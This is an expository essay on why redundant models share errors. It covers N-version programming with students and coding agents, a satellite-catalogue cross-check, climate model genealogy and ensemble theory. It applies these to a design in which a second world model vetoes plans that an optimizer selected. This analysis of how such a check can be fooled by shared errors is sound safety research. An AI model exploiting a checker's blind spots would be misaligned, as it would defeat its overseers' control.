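Adding more programs to a majority vote can make failure more likely. If 60 percent of programmers would get a particular input wrong, a single program fails on it 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of three fails 65 percent of the time, and a vote among a very large number of programs almost always fails.

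### Two methods instead of one

Eckhardt and Lee's two programmers come from the same population. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to two populations that use different methods, such as different algorithms. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. On a given input, both programs fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and averaging as before gives

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

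This formula has a covariance where the first had a variance. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and it is if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. A pair of programs, one written with each method, can then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard for each method, again with a difficulty of 0.1, but not necessarily the same 1 percent.

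| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failures | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times as many |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times as many |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | the same |
| None | none | none |

Even when 90 percent of two methods' hard inputs differ, the methods fail together ten times as often as independence predicts. The joint failure rate matches the prediction only if the two sets of hard inputs overlap no more than they would if scattered at random, which is a lot to expect of two attempts at the same problem. Still, the lower rows of the table are the reason for forced diversity, in which developers deliberately choose two methods that differ.

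### The experiment repeated with coding agents

N-version programming has been rare because each version needs its own team, which is expensive. Coding agents, AI systems that write and debug programs, have removed most of that cost. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 language models running in five agent systems and asked each for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

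More than half of the versions, 27, never failed. Even so, two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, where independence predicts 115. That is 3.7 times the expected count, compared with about ten times in 1986. The lower ratio is weak evidence of progress, because one very poor version, with 10,469 failures, accounts for nearly three-quarters of the expected count. When Ron and colleagues took each language separately, independence predicted 24 coincident failures for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. The observed number was 419 in all three.

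The identical counts come from programs computing the wrong circle. Some of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. For two of these conditions, many of the programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same for some triangles, but the circumcircle is larger for long, flat ones. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13, so a program with this fault wrongly reports that they don't fit.

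Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for a smaller group of failures, where the specification did not say how to measure an angle and two equivalent formulas gave different results after rounding, much like the cosine fault of 1986. The explanation is less convincing for the smallest-circle errors, because that problem is unambiguous. The geometry is slightly awkward and has a tempting shortcut, which models from several companies used.

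Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and the worst single version failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group. Voting therefore removed nearly every failure except those from the circle mistake, which remained in any group where at least two members had made it. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on those same 419 inputs. The 5,406 groups that include at least two of these 18 versions account for practically all the remaining failures.

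The two experiments used the same specification and the same definition of failure, so their results can be compared. The fifth row of the table and the 1986 entry in the sixth row are calculated from the published counts.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Coincident failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
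| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| How often a second version fails where a first has failed | 1.8% | about 15% |
| Average failures under three-way voting | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs were nearly twice as reliable as the students', but they were much less useful for checking one another. A second agent program would have missed about one in seven of the first program's failures, while a second student program would have missed about one in 54. Three-way voting also worked better with the students' programs.

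One shared mistake produces most of this difference, and each combination of model, agent system and language wrote the program only once, so another run might give quite different figures. The Shape of Code adds that later experiments with people also found lower failure rates than the 1986 students had. But the comparison does show that the reliability of individual versions is a poor guide to how well they check each other.

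A broader study suggests that the pattern isn't limited to missile geometry. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, simulated majority votes among the rest, and compared the gain in reliability with the gain that independent failures would have given. Groups of three achieved 43% of that gain, and groups of five achieved 44%. Reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five.

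The choice of model mattered most. When the programs in a group all came from one model, voting achieved only 0.27 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.24 with five. Mixing languages helped a little, and mixing prompts hardly helped at all, even though one prompt style asked for unconventional solutions. On a given problem, stronger models' failed tests overlapped less with those of other models, but programs by the same strong model still tended to fail the same tests. Most of the twelve models were small or already dated when the study appeared, so the exact fractions may not hold for newer ones.

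### When an optimizer chooses the input

These experiments all measured failures on inputs that nobody had chosen for their effect on a particular version. The difficulty model has the same limitation, because it averages over the inputs a program will meet in use. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that test results from one environment don't predict its reliability in another. An optimizer creates a very unusual environment, in which the checking model receives only plans that the planning model scored highly.

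The difficulty function can be adapted to this case by defining θ(x) as the probability that a randomly chosen team's world model would approve a bad plan x. If the optimizer returns x, a second team's model falsely accepts it with probability θ(x). The second model's expected false acceptance rate is therefore the average of θ over the bad plans the optimizer returns, not over bad plans in general.

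In the earlier example, with difficulties of 0 and 0.1, a second version misses 10 percent of failures whether they are picked at random or by an optimizer, because no input is harder than 0.1. If one input in a million also had a difficulty of 0.9, the second version would still miss about 10 percent of random failures, but its miss rate would be 90 percent if the optimizer's search ended up at one of those hard inputs.

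Whether the search ends up there depends on how much false reward each error produces, which the difficulty function leaves out. If the checking model doesn't share the most rewarding error, such as a mistyped variable, it will probably reject the plan. The rates of 1.8 and 15 percent describe chance failures, so they are neither upper nor lower limits for optimized plans.

Nogueira and colleagues repeated their analysis on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, and their score for shared failures rose from 2.04 to 3.39. They conclude that failures align more closely under difficult conditions. But the score is measured in standard deviations, so it also grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. The larger number of tests alone would raise the score from 2.04 to about 3.0 with no change in the underlying correlation,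 so the increase is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it appears.

### A vote and a veto

The other difference is that N-version programming usually takes a vote among the programs, because an aircraft in flight needs some answer, while the safeguard for plans lets the checking model veto a plan.

Some real systems with several versions work this way. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run on separate processors and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much, leaving the crew with backup procedures. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when two programs gave different outputs. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky write in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that nuclear plants commonly have several different protection channels, any one of which can shut down the reactor.

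A bad plan is less likely to be approved if any one checking model can veto it than if a majority decides. If each of N randomly chosen checking models would approve a bad plan x with probability θ(x), all of them approve it with probability θ(x)ᴺ. Adding a checker never raises this probability, but it doesn't lower it if every possible model would approve the plan. For the input that 60 percent of programmers get wrong, a majority of three programs fails 65 percent of the time, but all three fail only 22 percent of the time.

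Under majority voting, the circle mistake caused 5,406 of the 17,296 groups (31 percent) to fail. If the groups had acted only on unanimous answers, it would have caused failures only in the 816 groups (5 percent) where all three versions had made it.

A veto also makes some coincident failures harmless. Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority of versions went wrong, even if they went wrong in different ways and the voter could detect a problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that must deliver a result has failed if it delivers none. That is a good answer for a flight controller, but Joseph has a point when the system is checking a plan that nobody has started. If the checking model predicts disaster for the wrong reasons, the developers reject a plan they should have rejected anyway. Only errors in the plan's favour can cause a false acceptance,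 so the coincident failures in these experiments somewhat overstate the danger.

Each added checker causes more false rejections, because it makes its own mistakes. In the 1986 experiment, a system that let the worst program veto would have halted nearly 10,000 times in a million inputs, mostly for no good reason. The problem is worse with world models, because they are never exactly right. Two correct versions of the missile program agree on all 241 answers, so any difference proves that at least one is wrong. But two good world models will give somewhat different forecasts for every plan, so developers have to allow some difference between forecasts to accept any plans at all.

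## Errors from shared assumptions, definitions and code

The students who compared cosines made that mistake separately. Two teams can also get the same mistake from a common source, as they might if they import the same constant, copy the same approximation, misread the same manual or leave out the same variable. Their models can then agree exactly even though both are wrong.

Suppose two teams model a delivery drone's flight through a city, and both leave out the gusts that form between tall buildings. On any given route the omission adds the same error, S, to both predictions, and each model also has a private error, P. If S and the two private errors are all uncorrelated, and the private errors are equally large, the error correlation is

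ρ = Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(P)).

If S and P vary equally, ρ is 0.5. Suppose both teams then halve their private errors but still leave out the gusts. Each model becomes more accurate, but ρ rises to 0.8. The check also gets worse. If the errors are normal and the optimizer searches the same number of equally bad routes, the checking model's average overestimate of the chosen route grows by about a quarter, because the top score now comes mostly from the missing gusts and less from private error.

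Models can share assumptions about technology as well as physics. *Mind the hubris* (Puy and Saltelli, 2023) describes how, after the 2015 Paris Agreement, modellers added modules to the models that guide climate policy. These modules reach the 1.5 °C target by assuming heavy use of technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air, which were still in their infancy. Puy and Saltelli point out that the formal checks that find coding defects don't catch assumptions like this one. Two models that share it could both be free of bugs and show the same plan meeting the target, and the plan could then fail because the technology didn't work.

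### Seven matching counts

Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, documents a failure of this kind in the author's own data pipeline. The pipeline compares two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, CelesTrak and GCAT (the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects), and counts seven kinds of discrepancy between them. The pipeline is not a world model, but its safeguard followed the same logic of computing each result twice by different means and accepting it only if the two computations agreed.

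The program computed each of seven counts in two ways. One computation, in Python, counted directly from the catalogue files. The other used SPARQL, a database language, to query a graph of 2.3 million facts built from those files. The program was designed to stop with an error if the two results for any count differed. On the run that Rovai published, all seven pairs matched, but three of the counts were wrong.

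| What the pipeline counted | Both computations | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that one catalogue calls unreal and the other still carries | 22 | 22 |
| Unreal entries listed as in orbit | 1 | 1 |
| Objects whose loss of tracking CelesTrak does not record | 1,104 | 1,094 |
| Objects in orbit according to one catalogue and gone according to the other | 932 | 220 |
| Objects missing from a catalogue | 900 | 622 |
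| Objects without a catalogue number | 605 | 605 |
| Colliding identifiers | 3 | 3 |

The largest error came from how the pipeline read GCAT's status codes. The pipeline had a list, named GONE, of codes that meant an object had left orbit, and it treated every other code as "still in orbit". The list did not include the codes for docking and attachment. But a GCAT code marks the event that ended one phase of an object's flight, so a docking code doesn't show where the object is now. GCAT's record of the Gemini 8 spacecraft ends when it docked with a target vehicle, while CelesTrak records its landing. Both are correct, but the pipeline counted them as a contradiction. Docking and attachment codes accounted for 500 of the 932 supposed disagreements, and other phase-change codes for another 140.

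Both computations imported the GONE list, and the code for reading the files, from the same module. They used different languages and data structures only in the steps after the mistake, so no input could have made them disagree about a code. Rovai considers this worse than the N-version case, where programmers who share a specification can at least interpret it differently.

The other two wrong counts had simpler causes. The pipeline had never downloaded one of GCAT's four main files, so it reported 278 objects as missing from a catalogue that contained them. Ten of the 1,104 objects said to lack a CelesTrak entry had one.

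A separate validation program found 3,564 problems in the graph, exactly the sum of six of the seven counts, because it selected the same items from the same graph. The totals would have matched however wrong the counts were, so the match did not support the results.

### A correction that was also wrong

Rovai found the errors by going back to the sources on a second pass through the data. No check had failed, but the results had felt thin. GCAT's definitions page explained the status codes. Sorting 769 unexplained disagreements into groups revealed hundreds of objects listed as docked in one catalogue and as landed in the other. CelesTrak's fields showed that it does record lost tracking, for 1,292 objects.

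The corrected count of 261 was also wrong. Rovai had reclassified exploded and collided objects as gone, but by GCAT's definitions an object can survive a collision, and an exploded one may continue as a debris fragment. GCAT records these later phases in an event catalogue that the pipeline had never read. Including them removed 42 objects from the count and added one, for a total of 220. The 42 included Cosmos 2251 and Iridium 33, the satellites that collided in 2009, which both catalogues still list as in orbit.

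Rovai had by then turned the three manual checks into programs, which made the second error a fair test of them.

| Automated check | On the original code | On the corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| Does every status code have an assigned meaning? | Found nine codes without one | Found nothing, because the two misread codes had a meaning, though the wrong one |
| What do the disagreements consist of? | Showed 500 pairings of docking or attachment with an impact or landing | Showed 44 suspicious pairings, which Rovai took as confirmation |
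| Has the pipeline loaded every file the source lists? | Found the missing file | Found nothing, because it covered only the main catalogues |

Finding the second error took a line-by-line reading of GCAT's definitions. Even 220 is a reference count rather than the true number, since another GCAT file, which lists each object's latest phase, gives 219.

Most of the errors came from treating "unclassified" as "in orbit". If the pipeline had assigned no status to codes it did not recognize, it would have reported 208 disagreements, all of which remain after the later check. A checking model that treats whatever it leaves out as harmless has the same defect.

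### Asking a language model for an independent check

Rovai then tested whether language models would do better at writing a second computation. Three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) each received the defective code and a request for another way to get the count. Some requests were neutral, some asked for an "independent" path, and some forbade sharing code. Two other versions of the request included GCAT's definitions of the status codes. Each model made five attempts at each of the five requests, producing 75 programs in total.

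Seventy-two of the 75 programs returned 932. The definitions made almost no difference, since 29 of the 30 programs written with them also returned 932. According to a comment in one of these programs, it derived the meaning of the codes directly from the documentation. Of the three exceptions, one failed to read a file and returned zero, and two stopped without giving a count. One of the two that stopped, an Opus program, listed the codes nobody had classified, and it was the only one of the 75 that would have revealed the problem.

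The experiment covers one task and one family of models, and none of the models could fetch the event catalogue. They had also seen the code they were checking. The coding agents that wrote the missile program had received only a specification, and more than half of their accepted programs never failed. So the result is better evidence about the effect of starting a check from the work under review than about what language models can do. A reviewer who saw only the checking programs' new variable names, different structure and comments citing the documentation could easily have thought the programs were independent.

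### How climate models come to share code

Climate models are world models in the full sense, because they predict temperature, rainfall and other variables under a chosen path of greenhouse gas emissions. Dozens of institutes build them, and many run the same experiments for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). This has let researchers study shared errors in climate models more thoroughly than in almost any other kind of world model. The models discussed here come from CMIP's third, fifth and sixth phases.

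A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells, often 100 kilometres or more across. Most clouds are much smaller, so modellers approximate their combined effect with a formula called a parameterization. Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* that there are usually several defensible formulas. Independent teams might choose different ones, but the models average around 500,000 lines of code, according to Puy and Saltelli, and few teams write one from scratch.

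Some institutes adopt a whole component from another model. *ClimateSet* (2023), a collection of climate data for machine learning, gives the example of ACCESS-CM2, an Australian model that uses the same atmosphere component as Britain's HadGEM3 models. Other institutes copy an entire model and develop it under a new name. Teams also reimplement formulas from published papers, which can give two models the same approximation even if they share no code.

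*Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) traced the ancestry of 167 models from 38 institutes or groups of institutes, using papers, project records and websites. It sorted the models into 14 families by oldest ancestor. The published version, *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (2023), reduced the number to 12. The three largest families supplied about 70 percent of the model runs in CMIP6, up from 50 percent for the top three in CMIP3. By these counts, two CMIP6 runs picked at random would come from the same one of these three families nearly one time in five. The big families grew partly because their code was public or widely licensed. Models with private code mostly stayed at the centres that built them, regardless of quality.

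Researchers can also draw a family tree of models without seeing their code. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) compared how surface temperature or precipitation varied across space and time in each model's control simulation. It grouped the most similar models first, then joined the groups into a tree. Many of the branches linked models already known to be related because they came from one institution, used versions of the same atmosphere model, or were successive versions of one model. Its sequel (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that most CMIP5 models were still closely tied to their predecessors, although they agreed better with observations.

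Output only partly shows how models are related. Kuma and colleagues cite a study in which researchers generated a set of hydrological models with known relationships and could not fully recover them from the output. Related models can also behave differently. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024) notes that each centre tunes a shared component to work with the rest of its own model, which can change the results substantially. Predictions of warming vary widely within each of the two largest CMIP6 families, but all six models in the Hadley Centre family predict more warming than the average model.

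### Twenty-four models that count as eight

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how much error 24 models from CMIP3 share. For 35 quantities, from air temperature to ocean salinity, they compared each model's average for 1979–1999 with observations at every point on a map. They used the correlations between these error maps to estimate the effective number of models, which is how many models with uncorrelated errors would carry as much information as the 24.

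The models' error maps had a lot in common. For winter precipitation, the correlation between a model's errors and the average error map of all 24 models ranged from 0.52 to 0.81. If the models at those two extremes shared only that average pattern, their errors would correlate at about 0.81 × 0.52 = 0.42. The actual correlation was 0.36, so the common pattern is enough to explain their similarity.

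Pennell and Reichler removed the common pattern from each map before their main calculation. The 24 models were still equivalent to only 9 independent models by one method and 7.5 by another. With the pattern left in, the second method gave between three and four. This lower figure is the relevant one for checking a plan, because it includes the errors that every model makes. A 25th model of the same kind would have added 1 to 1.5 percent more information, compared with about 4 percent for an independent one.

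Shared code explains little of the correlation between the models' errors. After the common error pattern was removed, nine pairs of models still had significantly correlated errors, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. One pair was a German model and an Italian one that used the same atmospheric model. But when Pennell and Reichler dropped six models that had close relatives in the set, the effective number of models rose by less than 10 percent.

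Most of the similarity must therefore have another source. A likely one, described by Huang, Hammerling and colleagues (2020) in *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5*, is that even groups that never collaborate use similar physical assumptions and computational methods. A second team that writes all its own code will avoid the first team's coding errors but may well use the same approximations.

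The estimate of three to four needs two qualifications. Every model's error is measured against the same observations, so any fault in the observations appears in every error map and makes the models look more alike. The correlations are also calculated across places on a map of today's climate, so they can't stand in for the correlations across plans that the carry-over formula requires.

### Giving relatives less weight

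If some models are near copies, a plain average counts their shared result several times. Kuma and colleagues instead gave the oldest ancestor of each model family an equal weight and divided that weight among its descendants. They used this method to average effective climate sensitivity, an estimate of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The plain average rose by 0.47 °C between the CMIP5 and CMIP6 generations of models, but the family-weighted average rose by only 0.06 °C. Much of the increase may therefore reflect how many models the more sensitive families contributed, rather than a change in the science. However, the weighting widened the gap between the two generations in how much extra heat a doubling of carbon dioxide traps, from 0.11 to 0.19 watts per square metre.

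Other methods evaluate models by their results. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) weights the CMIP6 models by how well they forecast observations not used to fit the weights. It also reviews schemes that combine a model's accuracy with its independence, measured by how much its output differs from that of other models. One variant also includes differences between the models' future projections, so that a cluster of similar ones doesn't dominate the result.

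Adjusting for model dependence and bias can matter less than the remaining uncertainty. Huang and colleagues estimated both for CMIP5 models, and their projection for central North America in 2070–2100 was about 0.8 °C below the plain average. But the 90 percent ranges in their examples were 3 to 6 °C wide.

Weighting can keep a large family of models from dominating the average, but if every family makes the same error, that error remains in the average whatever the weights.

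### Shared truth and shared error

Models may also agree because they are right. Every competent team builds in the conservation of energy, and a checking model without it would be worse. Williamson and colleagues expect models to have much in common wherever scientists understand the physics well. Kuma and colleagues add that a team may copy a model because it is the best one available, in which case penalizing its descendants for resembling it discards good information. They also concede that models can produce similar output either because they have converged on reality or because they share code, which limits the use of similarity as a measure of dependence.

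In the satellite pipeline, four of the seven matching counts were correct and three were wrong, but the cross-check did not distinguish between them.

A short calculation shows that more models don't solve this. Suppose several models have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair has error correlation ρ. Shared error does not show in the differences between forecasts, so their visible spread, s², reflects only the private part, σ²(1 − ρ). Working backwards gives

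σ² = s² / (1 − ρ).

Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, derive the same correction by a longer statistical route. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the typical error is 0.5 °C when ρ is 0, 1 °C when ρ is 0.75, and 5 °C when ρ is 0.99. The forecasts would look the same in all three cases. Jewson and Hawkins thought it effectively impossible to estimate ρ from the data they had, and said it might be as high as 0.99. The only way they saw to estimate it from data was to compare the models' predictions with real outcomes that nobody had used to tune the models.

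Ignoring shared errors produces false precision. A climate scientist's blog post, *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010), works out that if models scattered independently around the truth, the models of the time would have put climate sensitivity between 2.7 and 3.4 °C with 90 percent confidence, a conclusion the post calls absurd.

Close agreement among newer models probably reflected accuracy at first. In *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) studied seven AI climate models trained to imitate ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. In their main comparison, after subtracting each model's own average, they found a variance of 0.73 K² between five AI models' land temperatures, against 2.18 K² for five conventional physics models. The AI models were also closer to ERA5. Over 1979–2014, the period of their training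 data, the seven had an average temperature error of −0.02 °C, compared with +0.44 °C for the physics models. The physics models' spread of temperatures was too wide.

None of the seven AI models takes carbon dioxide as an input, because the organizers of the comparison feared overfitting. The models' only external inputs are ocean temperatures and sea ice. When the organizers raised the ocean temperatures by 2 °C, two of the seven models simulated cooling across much of the world's land. The variance between the five models in the main comparison roughly doubled, so in this test their disagreement gave some warning of error.

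There was no such warning in 2015–2024, years the models had not trained on. Five of the seven had run slightly warm and two had run cold in the training years, but all seven ran cold in the later ones. Possible causes include the missing carbon dioxide and the models' shared training record. Whatever the cause, the error became clear only from the actual temperatures of those years.

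## Errors from shared training data and training methods

Seven AI climate models trained on the same record of past weather all simulated temperatures that were too low for 2015–2024. Learned world models can share an error like this without sharing any code, because their predictions depend mostly on their training data and training method. Much of what researchers know about such errors comes from ensembles, which are groups of models that predict the same thing and whose user averages the predictions or takes a vote. A checking model is used to veto predictions instead, but the arithmetic of averaging is still a good way to separate the errors that models share from the errors they don't.

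### What averaging removes

Suppose M models each predict the score of a plan whose true score is t. Call model i's prediction fᵢ and the average prediction f̄. Each prediction depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers that start the training, so imagine repeating the whole training process many times. By the definition of variance, the average prediction has an expected squared error of

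E[(f̄ − t)²] = (E[f̄] − t)² + Var(f̄).

The first term is the square of the bias, which is how far off the models are on average. The second is the variance of an average, which equals the sum of the M variances and the M(M − 1) covariances, divided by M². If var is the average variance of one model's prediction and cov is the average covariance between two models' predictions, then

E[(f̄ − t)²] = bias² + var/M + (1 − 1/M) cov.

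In *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (2005), Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo credit this bias-variance-covariance decomposition to Ueda and Nakano and note that Markowitz used an equivalent formula for investment portfolios in 1952.

If a plan's true score is 50, the models predict 53 on average, and each prediction has a standard deviation of 4, then the bias is 3 and the variance is 16.

| Models averaged | Squared error if predictions are uncorrelated | Squared error if their correlation is 0.5 |
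|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 13 | 19 |
| 16 | 10 | 17.5 |
| No limit | 9 | 17 |

Averaging 16 uncorrelated models removes nearly all of the error specific to each model, but the 9 points of error from their common bias remain. If the models' predictions are correlated, another 8 points remain no matter how many models are averaged.

The error from a shared data set can count as either bias or covariance, and averaging the models' predictions doesn't remove it in either case. If the data set is fixed and only the random seeds change, its quirks affect every model the same way in every repetition of the experiment, so the error is part of the bias. If all the models share a new data set in each repetition, the error changes from one repetition to the next and appears as covariance.

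The formula also gives the effective number of models. When there is no bias and all the models have the same variance and the same error correlation ρ, M of them are worth

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

models with uncorrelated errors. At ρ = 0.5, 16 models are worth 1.9, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

### What disagreement measures

A developer usually can't see a model's error, but can see how much several models disagree. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, call this disagreement the ambiguity of the ensemble. For a single input and equally weighted models, they prove that

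(f̄ − t)² = average of (fᵢ − t)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The ensemble's squared error is the average model's squared error minus the ambiguity. Suppose two models predict 57 and 49 for the plan that really scores 50. Their squared errors are 49 and 1, which average 25. Each prediction is 4 away from their mean of 53, so the ambiguity is 16, and the ensemble's squared error is 25 − 16 = 9.

The ambiguity doesn't depend on t, so it can be calculated without running the plan. If the plan scored 90, the two predictions would still have an ambiguity of 16, but the ensemble's squared error would be 1,369. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that high ambiguity always means a large average error, but low ambiguity doesn't guarantee a small one. Strongly biased networks learn very similar functions, so they agree even on inputs outside their training data.

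Brown and colleagues worked out how the two decompositions fit together. If all the models have the same expected prediction, their result simplifies to

expected ambiguity = (1 − 1/M)(var − cov).

The ambiguity does not depend on the bias, and it shrinks as covariance grows. Shared error makes a group of models less accurate but more unanimous. In the table above, the four correlated models have a larger error than the four uncorrelated ones (19 against 13), but they disagree only half as much (6 against 12).

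*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends this kind of formula to other measures of error, including the cross-entropy loss used to train language models. Right-or-wrong scoring has no such formula, and the effect of disagreement then depends on how the true answers are distributed.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied which differences in training make errors overlap less. They paired a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, with each of 82 other models and counted the images that exactly one of the two classified correctly. Most comparisons used only models with accuracies of 74 to 78 percent, to limit the effect of accuracy on the count. The count was lowest when the other model was a copy of ResNet-50 with a new random seed. It was higher for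 models with different training settings, followed by those with different architectures and then different training objectives, and highest for models trained on a different data set.

A network's random seed determines its starting weights and usually the order of its training data. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) reports that networks with different starting weights reach quite different solutions, whereas networks sampled from a single training run make similar predictions. In the image study, however, a new seed was still the smallest change.

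Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much models disagree when they share part of their training. They trained small language models partway, copied them, and continued training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. The later the copies separated, the less they disagreed. According to the formula fitted to these results, copies that separate halfway through would disagree about 63 percent less than fully independent runs, and copies that separate with a tenth of the training left would disagree 82 percent less. Among independent runs, changing the data order as well as the starting weights increased disagreement by only about 4 percent.

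This matters for two teams that adapt the same public model, because they share nearly all of their training. Many teams adapt a model by freezing it and training a small add-on, a technique called LoRA. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this to copies that separated five-eighths of the way through training, disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four. Combined with their formula, this means the copies disagree roughly 8 to 15 percent as much as independent runs do.

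Giving each model a different part of the data, to make their errors differ, does not reliably make an ensemble more accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks on 200 examples, withholding a different 40 from each. The ensemble was no more accurate than when every network saw all 200. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite later work in which ensembles of deep networks trained on subsets did no better than one network trained on everything. Each network loses some data, and what remains still comes from the same source and has the same gaps. Similarly, retraining Bastani and colleagues' simulated refugee models on resampled records reproduced the false gain in part or in full.

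Changing the architecture can alter how a model handles its input. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared two families of language models, Pythia and Mamba, trained on the same text. Pythia uses attention, the usual way for a language model to look back over its input, and Mamba uses a state-space model instead. Each model read a passage containing a false statement, such as the wrong capital for a country, and then answered a question about it.

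The largest Pythia model repeated the falsehood on 650 of 666 items, and the largest Mamba model on 566. Only 6 of Mamba's errors were on items where Pythia did not repeat it. If Mamba had been used to check Pythia, it would have repeated the falsehood on 560 of the 650 items that Pythia got wrong, or 86 percent. At the next size down, Mamba would have been a far better check, because it repeated the falsehood on fewer than 30 percent of items while Pythia did so on more than 96 percent. Architecture can make a big difference, but the gap varied too irregularly between model sizes to predict from the design.

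In the image study, changing the training objective reduced the overlap in errors more than changing the architecture did. For example, a network can learn to recognize two altered versions of an image as the same, rather than to name what the image shows. But the evidence is limited because only two models used a new objective with the same training data.

The model most unlike ResNet-50 was ALIGN, which was trained on a separate and much larger collection of images with a different objective. ResNet-50 was right on 76.5 percent of the test images and ALIGN on 75.5 percent. Combined, they were right on 83.4 percent, making over a quarter fewer errors than either model alone. CLIP, also trained on its own image collection, was better than ResNet-50 at man-made objects but worse at nature. The models whose errors overlapped least tended to differ in both data and objective, so the study doesn't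 show how much of the gain came from data alone.

Large language models from different developers may make similar errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models from competing developers on 300 writing systems and compared how often each model attributed a feature to them with how common the feature really is. The models' deviations from the true frequencies had an average correlation of 0.937. Their raw error rates were less alike. The paper attributes the shared pattern of deviations to the written record that all four models learned from.

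### A gap in the data

Sadi and colleagues also gave their largest Pythia and Mamba models 200 obscure factual questions to answer from memory. Each model got three right, and both answered 182 of the questions wrong. This overlap isn't evidence of correlated errors, because Pythia gave 187 wrong answers and Mamba 195, so unrelated errors would also have coincided on about 182 questions. The test does show that a different architecture didn't make up for facts that neither model had learned.

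In another experiment, researchers took 111 flawed answers from three chat models, found the first wrong fact in each, and asked about that fact separately. The models answered correctly only twice, so in nearly every case the knowledge was missing.

Training can't fill such a gap, for a simple reason. It adjusts a model f to reduce its average error over the records, for example

L(f) = Σ p(x)(f(x) − t(x))²,

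where t(x) is the true result for input x and p(x) is the share of the records that have that input. If an input never occurs, p(x) is zero and the model's prediction for it drops out of the sum. A model that predicts success there and a model that predicts disaster get the same L. What the model predicts for that input depends on how it extrapolates from other inputs, and that depends on preferences built into its architecture and training method, such as a preference for smooth or simple relationships.

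Suppose two teams in warm countries each record their own cars braking from 20 metres per second, in air temperatures from 5 to 35 °C. The cars stop in about 25 metres whatever the temperature, so both teams' models learn to ignore it. For a road at −5 °C, both models will probably still predict 25 metres. But if the road is icy, a car might slow by only 1 metre per second every second and take 200 metres to stop.

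Two teams that share no data, code or staff, and make no programming mistakes, can still build models that make the same errors in cold weather if both train only on warm-weather recordings. A hundred times as many of these recordings would only make the models agree more closely. A robot model trained on recordings without falls has the same problem when a plan makes the robot fall.

Different architectures add their own errors, but they don't remove the errors that come from shared training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the related argument that merely fitting a language model to its training distribution produces errors, and that a particular architecture can introduce more.

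Models sometimes disagree where they lack data, which is a warning that their predictions may be wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement could be several times higher on specialized text, such as chess games, chemical formulas and mathematical proofs, than on ordinary text. But models disagree only if they extrapolate differently. In the icy road example, they would agree on the wrong answer because the recordings clearly support it.

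### Large models from different developers

Two world models from competing companies would differ in random seed, architecture, code and at least some of their data. The closest large-scale evidence on such pairs comes from language models.

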